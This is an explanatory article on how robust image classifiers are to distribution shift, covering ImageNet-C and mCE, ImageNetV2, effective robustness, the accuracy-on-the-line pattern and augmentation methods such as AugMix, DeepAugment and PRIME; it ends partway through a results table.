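# How robust image recognition is to distribution shift, and how fast it is likely to improve

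## What robustness means in image recognition and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Developers train the network by repeatedly running labelled pictures through it and adjusting its internal weights until its answers mostly match the labels. The standard dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from king penguins to cheeseburgers. Developers keep another 50,000 validation pictures out of training and use them as a test. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly, and its error rate is the remaining share.

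A good classifier trained on ImageNet will usually recognize a cheeseburger in an ordinary photograph. Its answer may change if the photograph is taken through a fogged-up window or with a shaking camera, or if the burger is a plastic toy, even though people would still recognize it easily. A distribution shift is a systematic difference like this between the pictures a model was trained on and the pictures it is later given. The rule that links pictures to correct labels stays the same, but the pictures look different. A classifier is robust if its accuracy holds up under such a shift.

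*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy often falls by as much as 30 to 40 percent between clean and naturally degraded pictures. Even ordinary changes in conditions can reduce accuracy. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a medical model trained on images from one hospital may do badly on images from another that uses different equipment, even though doctors can read both.

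### Corruptions, natural shifts and adversarial changes

Drenkow and colleagues found that researchers use "robustness" to mean anything from plain test accuracy to resistance against deliberate attack, mostly without a formal definition. Asking where the change in the picture comes from clears up much of the confusion.

A corruption is a change that a program makes to an existing picture, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Running a fog routine over the cheeseburger photograph, for example, produces a corrupted picture whose label is still "cheeseburger". *MNIST-C* (2019), a set of corrupted handwritten digits, requires that a human viewer still perceive the same label. Otherwise a wrong answer would reveal nothing about the classifier.

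Natural shifts come from collecting different real pictures of the same classes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) counts a shift as natural only if the test set consists of unmodified images. The mildest example is ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs gathered by a procedure close to the original one. ImageNet-Sketch replaces photographs with sketches. ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as the toy cheeseburger reproduced in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026). ImageNet-A is confusingly known as a "natural adversarial" set. Its makers downloaded labelled photographs and kept those that ResNet-50 misclassified. (ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network, a type of model that applies small local filters across the picture, layer after layer.) ImageNet-A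 still belongs with the natural shifts, because its photographs were chosen to be difficult but not altered.

An adversarial change is one that an opponent computes to make one particular classifier fail. It is usually too small for a person to notice, so a photo of a burger can look untouched even though the classifier now labels it "teapot".

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe the contrast between corruptions and adversarial changes as one of average case against worst case. Write x for a picture, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Then:

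Corruption robustness = the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

Adversarial robustness = the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ smaller than a set budget b

Because the corruption score is an average, one misclassified foggy picture among thousands barely changes it, while a single successful δ is enough to count a picture as lost. The opponent also tailors δ to the model under attack, whereas the fog is the same for every classifier. The two sets of changes hardly overlap in size. Drenkow and colleagues point out that ordinary salt-and-pepper noise easily exceeds the budgets used in adversarial research. A good score on one kind of robustness is therefore weak evidence about the other.

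Researchers define "distribution shift" differently. Drenkow and colleagues would reserve the term for real changes in the world that produces the pictures, as when a system built for one country's street signs is used in another country. In their scheme, snow on a sign in Florida is a rare draw from the same distribution. The distinction is sensible, but most authors use the term more loosely. Taori and colleagues, for example, count both corruptions and adversarial changes as "synthetic" distribution shifts. Most published scores are based on the looser definition.

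### How ImageNet-C is built

The usual test for corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation pictures, each at five levels of severity, so our cheeseburger picture has 75 corrupted versions and the 50,000 validation pictures become 3.75 million. Researchers still use the test; *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, includes detailed results on it.

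The corruptions fall into four groups. The table lists them with the error rate of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet's error on the clean pictures is 43.5%.

| Group | Corruption and AlexNet's error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
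| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% |

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a picture taken in low light, and impulse noise resembles the scattered wrong-coloured pixels caused by bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards its subject, and frost imitates ice on the lens. The elastic corruption stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture, and JPEG adds the blockiness of strong compression. Where possible, the corruption also varies from picture to picture, so that no two photographs get the same fog cloud. The severities run from barely visible to so strong that some pictures at level five may be unrecognisable to anyone.

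ImageNet-C is supposed to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen in training, so developers should not train on the benchmark's corruptions. The 2018 preprint, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, ruled out training on any of the 75. The 2019 version keeps the rule but adds that anyone who trains on them anyway should say so clearly. Developers may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring. They can tune a method on four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) that do not count towards the score.

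The rule exists because training on one kind of corruption often helps with that kind and little else. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other blurs. A model trained on all 15 corruptions could score very well and still fail on a sixteenth. Researchers have not always followed the rule, on ImageNet-C or elsewhere. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of non-adversarial robustness and found that 18 used corruptions in training. In 10 of those, the training corruptions appeared to match the test corruptions.

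### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

One could simply average a classifier's error over all 75 versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to, because some corruptions are much harder than others and they wanted the scores to be comparable. So they divide by AlexNet's error first. For a corruption c, let E(c) be the classifier's error averaged over the five severities, and A(c) the same figure for AlexNet. The corruption error, in percent, is

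CE(c) = 100 × E(c) / A(c)

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

mCE = (CE(Gaussian noise) + CE(shot noise) + … + CE(JPEG)) / 15

A lower mCE is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a model that does worse scores above 100, so an mCE is not the percentage of pictures a model gets wrong.

ResNet-50 has a published corruption error of 66 on fog, which means its error rate is 66% of AlexNet's. AlexNet gets 81.9% of the foggy pictures wrong, so ResNet-50 gets about 0.66 × 81.9 = 54% wrong, fewer than the two in three that a score of 66 might suggest.

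The same arithmetic gives a rough conversion for whole scores. AlexNet's 15 errors in the table average 78.9%, so

plain error rate ≈ 0.789 × mCE

An mCE of 75 means that the classifier gets roughly 59% of the corrupted pictures wrong, an mCE of 50 roughly 39%, and an mCE of 30 roughly 24%. These conversions are approximate because no model beats AlexNet by the same proportion on every corruption, but they tend to be close. For example, ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 converts to 60.5%, and calculating the error rate corruption by corruption gives 61.0%. Some papers also report the plain average error rate. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does this, and it mentions that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C pictures in slightly different ways, so a difference of a few tenths between two papers may not be meaningful.

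Because the mCE divides by AlexNet's error, which is low on brightness, a one-point improvement on brightness lowers the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a one-point improvement on impulse noise. Apart from that, every corruption counts equally. The formal definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by their real-world frequencies, but the benchmark uses equal weights because nobody knows those frequencies. Drenkow and colleagues object that natural conditions differ widely in how often they occur and how serious their consequences are. I think they are right for anyone choosing a model for a particular job, but equal weights do less harm when tracking a field over time, because they stay fixed.

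The mCE mixes two things: how good a classifier is in general, and how much it suffers from the damage. A model with fewer errors on clean pictures will normally have fewer on foggy ones too, without being any less sensitive to fog. The relative mCE isolates the suffering. It subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = 100 × (E(c) − E(clean)) / (A(c) − A(clean))

and then averages over the 15 corruptions as before. With a clean error of 23.9%, ResNet-50 loses about 30 points to fog, where AlexNet loses 38.4, so its relative corruption error is 79. On JPEG compression the picture reverses. ResNet-50 still makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet there (a corruption error of 77), but it drops about 23 points from its clean performance against AlexNet's 17, and its relative corruption error is 132. Whether a network has become "more robust" to compression depends on which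 of these two numbers one reads, and the choice matters a good deal for the record of the years after 2012. Taori and colleagues later proposed a measure with a similar purpose, effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted pictures beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

### What "far from mature" can mean

We can use these measures to test the claim that we should expect further gains in robustness to distribution shift because the research is young and its methods are far from mature.

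The trouble is that "far from mature" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

Room for improvement can mean that a gap remains between classifiers and people, or between classifiers and the best performance possible. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant this when they saw "wide room for improvement" on ImageNet-C. For some natural shifts the target is fairly clear. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, according to work that Taori and colleagues cite, so a classifier's drop between the two can't be explained by harder pictures. The target is less clear on ImageNet-C, because the most severe corruptions destroy information and an error of zero is probably out of reach. Human performance is not always a useful target either. On *LAION-C*, a newer test with stranger distortions, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that the best models matched or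 beat the best of their human observers. A gap shows only that there is room for gains, and many old problems have room left but no progress.

A second meaning is that new methods still bring large improvements. The claim depends most on this meaning, since it concerns speed, and the evidence for it has to be a series of scores over time. Counts of papers are a poor substitute. The search by Drenkow and colleagues, which ran from January 2012 to July 2021, found only 53 studies that met their criteria, and purely adversarial work made up nearly half of what they excluded. This suggests that few people work in the field, but it doesn't show how much new papers will reduce the error.

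Finally, a field may be immature because its gains fail to carry over to shifts that nobody prepared for. A developer could bring the error on all 15 corruptions close to its minimum and still have a classifier that misclassifies the toy cheeseburger. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks et al. (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found methods that helped consistently with changes of texture but not with changes of geography, and none that helped consistently with every kind of shift they tested. This kind of immaturity can persist while headline scores improve quickly. It is also the hardest kind to measure, because a shift stops being unforeseen once it is in a published test, and sometimes earlier. Li and colleagues found that the web collections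 used to train many recent models already contained pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions.

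## 2012 to 2021: robustness rose no faster than ordinary accuracy

Hendrycks and Dietterich used ImageNet-C to check whether several years of progress on clean photographs had also made classifiers more robust. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, a network from 2015, while the error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. But the relative mCE, which counts only the accuracy that a network loses to the corruptions, worsened slightly, from 100 to 105.

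The table gives several networks' scores, roughly in order of age. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how many points higher the error rate is on corrupted pictures than on clean ones.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Points lost to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 43 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 43 |
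| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 37 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 32 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 31 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 28 |

ResNet-50 was 18 points more accurate than AlexNet on pictures corrupted by effects such as fog and noise, but it was also 20 points more accurate on clean ones. Its higher general accuracy can explain its whole advantage on the corrupted pictures. This is why Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that from AlexNet to ResNet, corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed".

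That conclusion depends somewhat on measuring robustness by the percentage points of accuracy a network loses on corrupted pictures. This measure penalizes more accurate networks because they have more correct answers to lose. AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures and ResNet-50 kept about 51%, so a proportional measure would show some progress.

The finding also covers only the years up to ResNet. DenseNet and ResNeXt, two slightly later designs that combine more of their intermediate features, did improve robustness. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones, which general accuracy can't explain. Size also helped, as ResNeXt-101 lost 28 points to corruption while the smaller ResNeXt-50 lost 31.

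Hendrycks and Dietterich ran the pictures through a standard denoising program before classifying them, and ResNet-50's mCE got worse, rising from 76.7 to 82.1. The program probably smoothed away fine detail in pictures that had no noise to remove. Evening out the contrast instead helped a little, lowering the mCE to 74.5.

### Comparisons with people

These error rates are more worrying because people don't fail on the same pictures. By 2017 the best networks matched people on clean photographs, as *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) reported, but they did worse than people on damaged ones.

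For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people online and asked them to tell ten breeds of dog apart. The participants studied 25 example pictures of each breed, then saw test pictures with either noise or blur, starting at the highest of five strengths. If someone got a picture wrong, they saw it again later with less noise or blur. Dodge and Karam put three networks, including ResNet-50, through the same procedure.

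The people averaged 92.9% on clean pictures, roughly level with the networks, but were far ahead on noisy and blurred ones. Further training on noise or blur helped the networks but did not bring them up to the human level. The networks also made different mistakes from the people. When pictures were heavily damaged, the networks without this extra training put most of them into one or two breeds, regardless of the dog's actual breed.

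In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran a larger laboratory comparison of people and networks, with 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask, so people had little time to do more than a network does in a single pass. They then chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bottle and truck. Only three to six people took part in each experiment, but each judged more than a thousand pictures.

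People and the three standard networks did about equally well when the pictures lost their colour or had their colours reversed. People were more robust to all the other changes. Their lead was small for low contrast and large for noise, blur and rotation. One of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture with strong noise as "bottle".

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on distorted pictures, using essentially the ResNet-50 design. Each network beat the human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on. Dodge and Karam's networks had not done this, but their extra training used only 250 pictures. But the gains did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Even a network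 that did well on all eight distortions it had trained on got only 11 to 14% right on a type of noise left out of its training. Chance was 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

A ResNet could cope with severe noise if developers trained it on that noise, so its design was not what held it back. But what it learned did not carry over to other kinds of noise. Of the three meanings of "far from mature", the human comparisons support two, room for improvement and a failure to carry over. They provide no evidence about the speed of improvement, because each measured performance at only one point in time.

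### ImageNetV2

All of these experiments used pictures that researchers had damaged on purpose. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. This test should have been much easier for the networks than the damaged pictures.

Recht and colleagues took candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original pictures, and kept to ones uploaded in a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 pictures and marked the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who marked it was its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original validation pictures, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for those too. They then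 drew ten new pictures per class with matching frequencies and removed labelling mistakes by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best network of the time from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the top-5 measure, which accepts an answer if the correct class is among a network's five best guesses, the best network dropped from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89% on the original pictures, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

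The natural suspicion was that developers had tuned their networks to the old test. They had been comparing designs on the same 50,000 validation pictures for years. If that were the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. In fact they lost slightly less, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. The scores fell close to a straight line:

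accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Because the slope is above 1, every point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one.

Recht and colleagues traced the drop to the choice of pictures. They built two more correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they took the ten pictures per class that the most workers had marked, and 3.2 points lower when they drew at random from pictures that at least 70% of workers had marked. On the test set with matched frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower. This 14-point range is as large as the entire spread among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. The size of a single drop therefore depends as much on the test as on the classifier, so comparing many classifiers on the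 same pair of tests is more informative.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2020, with their 204 models and 213 test conditions. They fitted a line to 78 standard models, which had trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method, and measured how far the other models rose above it. For a model f with accuracy acc₁ on the ordinary test and acc₂ on the shifted one, effective robustness is

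ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for an ordinary accuracy of x. A model on the line has a ρ of zero.

The ImageNetV2 formula above can serve as β. Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2. The line gives 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 1.4 points. Another model scores 70% and 61%. The line gives 57.5%, so its effective robustness is 3.5 points. The second model gets fewer of the new pictures right, but it does better than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. (Taori and colleagues fitted their line on a scale that stretches the range near 0 and 100%, so their values would differ slightly.)

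A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. If a classifier on the line starts guessing at random on half of the pictures, both of its accuracies fall by about half, which moves it above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data when a developer applies a method to it. A worthwhile method should improve both measures.

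Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, can produce effective robustness while lowering accuracy on shifted images. On one test that counts a model's worst answer across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the method lowered ResNet-50 models' accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

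On new photographs such as those in ImageNetV2, almost no robustness method lifted models above the line. The only broad exception was training on far more data, and even that worked unevenly. One model trained on 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on the same collection fell slightly below the line, with an effective robustness of −0.23. Training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet reduced accuracy but left models on the line, so the number of pictures alone didn't explain why some models rose above it.

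Taori and colleagues also measured how weakly robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Some methods did carry over to particular natural shifts. For example, a model trained on heavily altered pictures had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions.

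Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This abrupt change comes from how ImageNet-A's makers chose the photographs, since a set of one model's failures is especially hard for that model and others like it. Fast gains on such a test are poor evidence that robustness in general is improving fast.

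### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues checked how widely the straight-line pattern held by training and testing more than 3,000 models. These ranged from modern networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

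The table shows how well a straight line fits the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy when both are plotted on a probit scale. This scale converts an accuracy p into Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the ends of the range, so a move from 98% to 99% counts for more than a move from 50% to 51%. An R² of 1 means that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly.

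| Training pictures | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
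| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Where a straight line closely fit the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, the usual choices in model design and training made little difference to the fit. On CIFAR-10.2, for example, Miller and colleagues varied model size, training length and the number of training images, and each change moved models along the same line.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple explanation for such a line. Suppose every model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures in a test follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If a model's chance of getting a picture right is Φ(skill − difficulty), its accuracy on the whole test is

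accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test is then a straight-line function of skill, so the two accuracies form a straight line when plotted against each other. The shift's changes to μ and σ determine the line's position and slope, and better models lie further up it. This assumes that one number, skill, describes a model on both tests.

That assumption fails in some important cases. In one of the tests, models had to decide whether tissue samples from breast cancer patients contained a tumour. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Ordinary accuracy was therefore almost useless for predicting how well a model would do at the new hospital, and a wrong forecast in this kind of application could do harm.

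Noise was another exception. In a mathematical model by Miller and colleagues, each class is a cloud of points. A line appears if the shift rescales the clouds and moves them in a random direction, but it breaks down if the shift changes their shape. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes their shape because it treats every pixel independently. To test this, Miller and colleagues made noise with the same statistical pattern as the CIFAR-10 pictures, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. In the model, the line also fails when an adversary chooses the shift based on the classifier, and when a classifier has seen extra data that contain information about the shift.

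Extra data did sometimes change the line in practice. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on CIFAR-10 followed a separate line, with a smaller drop in accuracy. CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures on the web, also landed slightly above the usual line. But ImageNet models that then trained on CIFAR-10 in the normal way lost most of their advantage, becoming more accurate but returning to the usual line.

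### Later tests of the line

*Accuracy on the Line* included several kinds of shift, but most of its good fits came from a few families of datasets. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues tested a wider range of datasets in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on new tasks to get more than 31,000 models, and compared the models' ordinary and shifted accuracy across 172 pairs of datasets.

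Accuracy on the shifted pictures rose in a clear line with ordinary accuracy for only some of the pairs of datasets. For others, models with nearly identical ordinary accuracy differed widely on the shifted pictures, as they had on the tissue samples. Sometimes every model failed on the shifted pictures, however good it was on the ordinary ones, and sometimes there was no visible pattern. But Wenzel and colleagues never found a pair where higher ordinary accuracy systematically went with lower accuracy on the shifted pictures. Of the measures they took on the ordinary dataset, including accuracy on corrupted copies of its pictures, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor of performance under a natural shift.

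However, accuracy on the shifted test can fall as accuracy on the ordinary test rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with features that have no real bearing on the class, can be enough to cause this. Their result is a warning for anyone who trains on carelessly labelled data, but it doesn't overturn the pattern that Wenzel and colleagues saw across their datasets.

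*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extended this regularity to how often pairs of models give the same answer, and used that rate to predict accuracy under shift. Developers can measure agreement on unlabelled pictures, which are often all they have from a new setting.

### Forecasting from ordinary accuracy

The line was more useful on some tests than on others to a forecaster who could predict only ordinary accuracy. ImageNetV2 was close to the ideal case. Someone who expected a model's ImageNet accuracy to rise from 75% to 80% could use the line to predict a rise from about 63% to 69% on ImageNetV2. Miller and colleagues conjectured that such predictions would be accurate to within one point for models trained in the standard way on the original training set. The same forecast implied that the gap between the two tests would close very slowly, by about half a point for every five points gained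 in ordinary accuracy.

This weakens the argument from the youth of the field, at least for these years and for shifts of this kind. Accuracy on new photographs did improve between 2012 and 2021, but nearly all of the improvement came from the large, well-established effort to build better classifiers in general. Knowing that robustness research was new therefore helped a forecaster little. It was reasonable to expect accuracy on ImageNetV2 to keep pace with ordinary accuracy until someone found a method that changed the relationship between the two.

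To predict a model's accuracy at a new hospital or on an unfamiliar kind of noise, a forecaster needed test results from that setting, or at least from a similar one. On ImageNet-C, a forecast from ordinary accuracy alone would have been too pessimistic. By 2020, Taori and colleagues had found several models that did much better on corrupted images than their ordinary accuracy predicted, though the same models showed little or no such advantage on ImageNetV2.

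## 2018 to 2021: training on altered images cut the errors quickly

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its training pictures. Between 2019 and 2021 it became the main way to make a classifier do better on ImageNet-C than expected from its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Developers had long cropped and mirrored their pictures, but the benefits of stronger alterations were narrow. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that a network trained on one kind of noise learned to handle that kind and little else. The newer methods varied the alterations so much that a network could not memorize them.

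### AugMix

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built varied pictures out of simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or shearing a picture or reducing its number of colour levels. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, a program makes three copies and applies one to three randomly chosen operations to each. It averages the results pixel by pixel, using random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. Then it blends the average with the original photograph, using a random share m between 0 and 1:

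altered picture = m × original + (1 − m) × (w₁ × copy₁ + w₂ × copy₂ + w₃ × copy₃)

A long chain of operations would add variety too, but the burger would soon become unrecognizable. Blending keeps the result close to the original.

AugMix also adds a consistency loss. During training, the program makes two altered versions of each picture. It compares the class probabilities that the network gives for the original (p) with those for the altered versions (p₁ and p₂). If the network is 90% sure of "cheeseburger" for the original but only 40% sure for a tilted version, the disagreement raises the loss that training tries to minimize:

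loss = classification loss on the original + λ × JS(p, p₁, p₂)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average M:

JS(p, p₁, p₂) = (KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)) / 3

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. JS is zero when the network gives all three pictures the same probabilities.

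To follow the rules of ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix any operations that overlap with the benchmark's corruptions, including changes to contrast and brightness, noise, and blur. AugMix still lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%. Their standard ResNet-50 was somewhat worse than the usual one, and later papers give an mCE of 76.7 without AugMix and 65.3 with it.

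They measured how much each part of the method helped on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to the small CIFAR-10 images. Random chains of operations alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending brought it down to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss brought it to 11.2%. The random operations accounted for most of this improvement, but they helped less on ImageNet, where using them without the other two parts lowered the mCE only from 80.6 to 76.1.

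### DeepAugment

Hendrycks et al. introduced DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which first appeared in June 2020. DeepAugment alters images by passing them through image-to-image networks. The paper used EDSR, which raises an image's resolution, and CAE, which compresses an image and reconstructs it.

DeepAugment alters such a network while a picture passes through it. It sets some of the network's weights to zero, for example, or reverses their signs, and makes similar changes to the signals between layers. The cheeseburger comes out recognizable but distorted in ways that nobody would have designed by hand. Each of the two networks produces one distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean pictures.

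DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 60.4 using both EDSR and CAE, compared with 64.0 using EDSR alone and 67.0 using CAE alone. On ImageNet-R, untrained image-to-image networks with random weights worked as well as EDSR and CAE together. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the mCE further, to 53.6.

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) replaced the random disturbances with ones chosen to make the classifier fail. The best result from this method on its own, with a single image-to-image network, lowered the mCE from 82.4 to 78.3 but also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 74.9% to 60.3%.

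### PRIME

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, objected that methods like DeepAugment had become so intricate that nobody could tell which parts mattered. They used just three families of random changes. One passes the picture through a small random filter, one shifts its pixels by smoothly varying amounts, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it, and one remaps its colours along a random wavy curve. If x(r) is the colour at position r, the changes are

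filter: x → x ∗ (δ + ω′)

warp: x(r) → x(r + τ′(r))

colour: x(r) → x(r) + Σ βₙ sin(πn x(r))

The symbol ∗ stands for applying a filter, and δ is the filter that leaves a picture unchanged. Setting the random parts, ω′, τ′ and βₙ, to zero returns the original picture. Modas and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to make each family as random as possible for a given strength and smoothness. They chose the maximum strengths by eye so that objects stayed recognizable. PRIME then chains up to three changes and blends the results, much as AugMix does.

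ResNet-50 trained with PRIME had an mCE of 57.5, or 51.3 with DeepAugment added. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, PRIME's colour changes raised a smaller network's accuracy on noisy pictures from 27% to 67%, although PRIME adds no noise. The warps helped mainly with blur. All three kinds of image change together raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 49.7% to 68.8%.

The table compares the methods on ResNet-50, using figures that Modas and colleagues collected. The last column is calculated from their figures.

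| Training method | Clean error | mCE | Points lost to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 37 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 29 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 24 |
| PRIME | 23.0% | 57.5 | 22 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 18 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 24.5% | 51.3 | 16 |

AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the mCE by 23 points, as much as the whole advance from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Better general accuracy can't explain the drop this time, because the error on clean pictures rose slightly. A larger network helped much less. ResNet-152, with more than twice as many weights as ResNet-50, had an mCE of 69.3. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's mCE to 94.0.

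Most of the improvement came quickly, with AugMix in December 2019 and DeepAugment six months later. By December 2021, PRIME had lowered the best of these scores by only another 2.3 points. When Modas and colleagues made PRIME's changes to the training images stronger, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose and accuracy on clean ones fell slightly, until the changes became so strong that both fell.

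### Renditions, real blur and French shops

Hendrycks et al. also tested whether augmentation helped with natural shifts, using a new dataset they made called ImageNet-R. The instructions for the original ImageNet had allowed only photographs, so Hendrycks et al. looked for other kinds of pictures, such as paintings and drawings, by searching mainly on Flickr for phrases like "lighthouse cartoon". After crowd workers and graduate students had checked the results, 30,000 pictures in 200 classes remained.

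The table gives error rates on four natural shifts. The augmentation column shows results for AugMix and DeepAugment used together, except for the French shops, where it shows AugMix alone. The last column is for a ResNet-50 that first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million labelled pictures.

| Test | ResNet-50 | With augmentation | ResNet-152 | With more training pictures |
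|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 53.2% | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| Blurry photographs | 58.7% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 97.8% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 88.6% |
| Shops in France | 56.7% | 55.4% | not tested | not tested |

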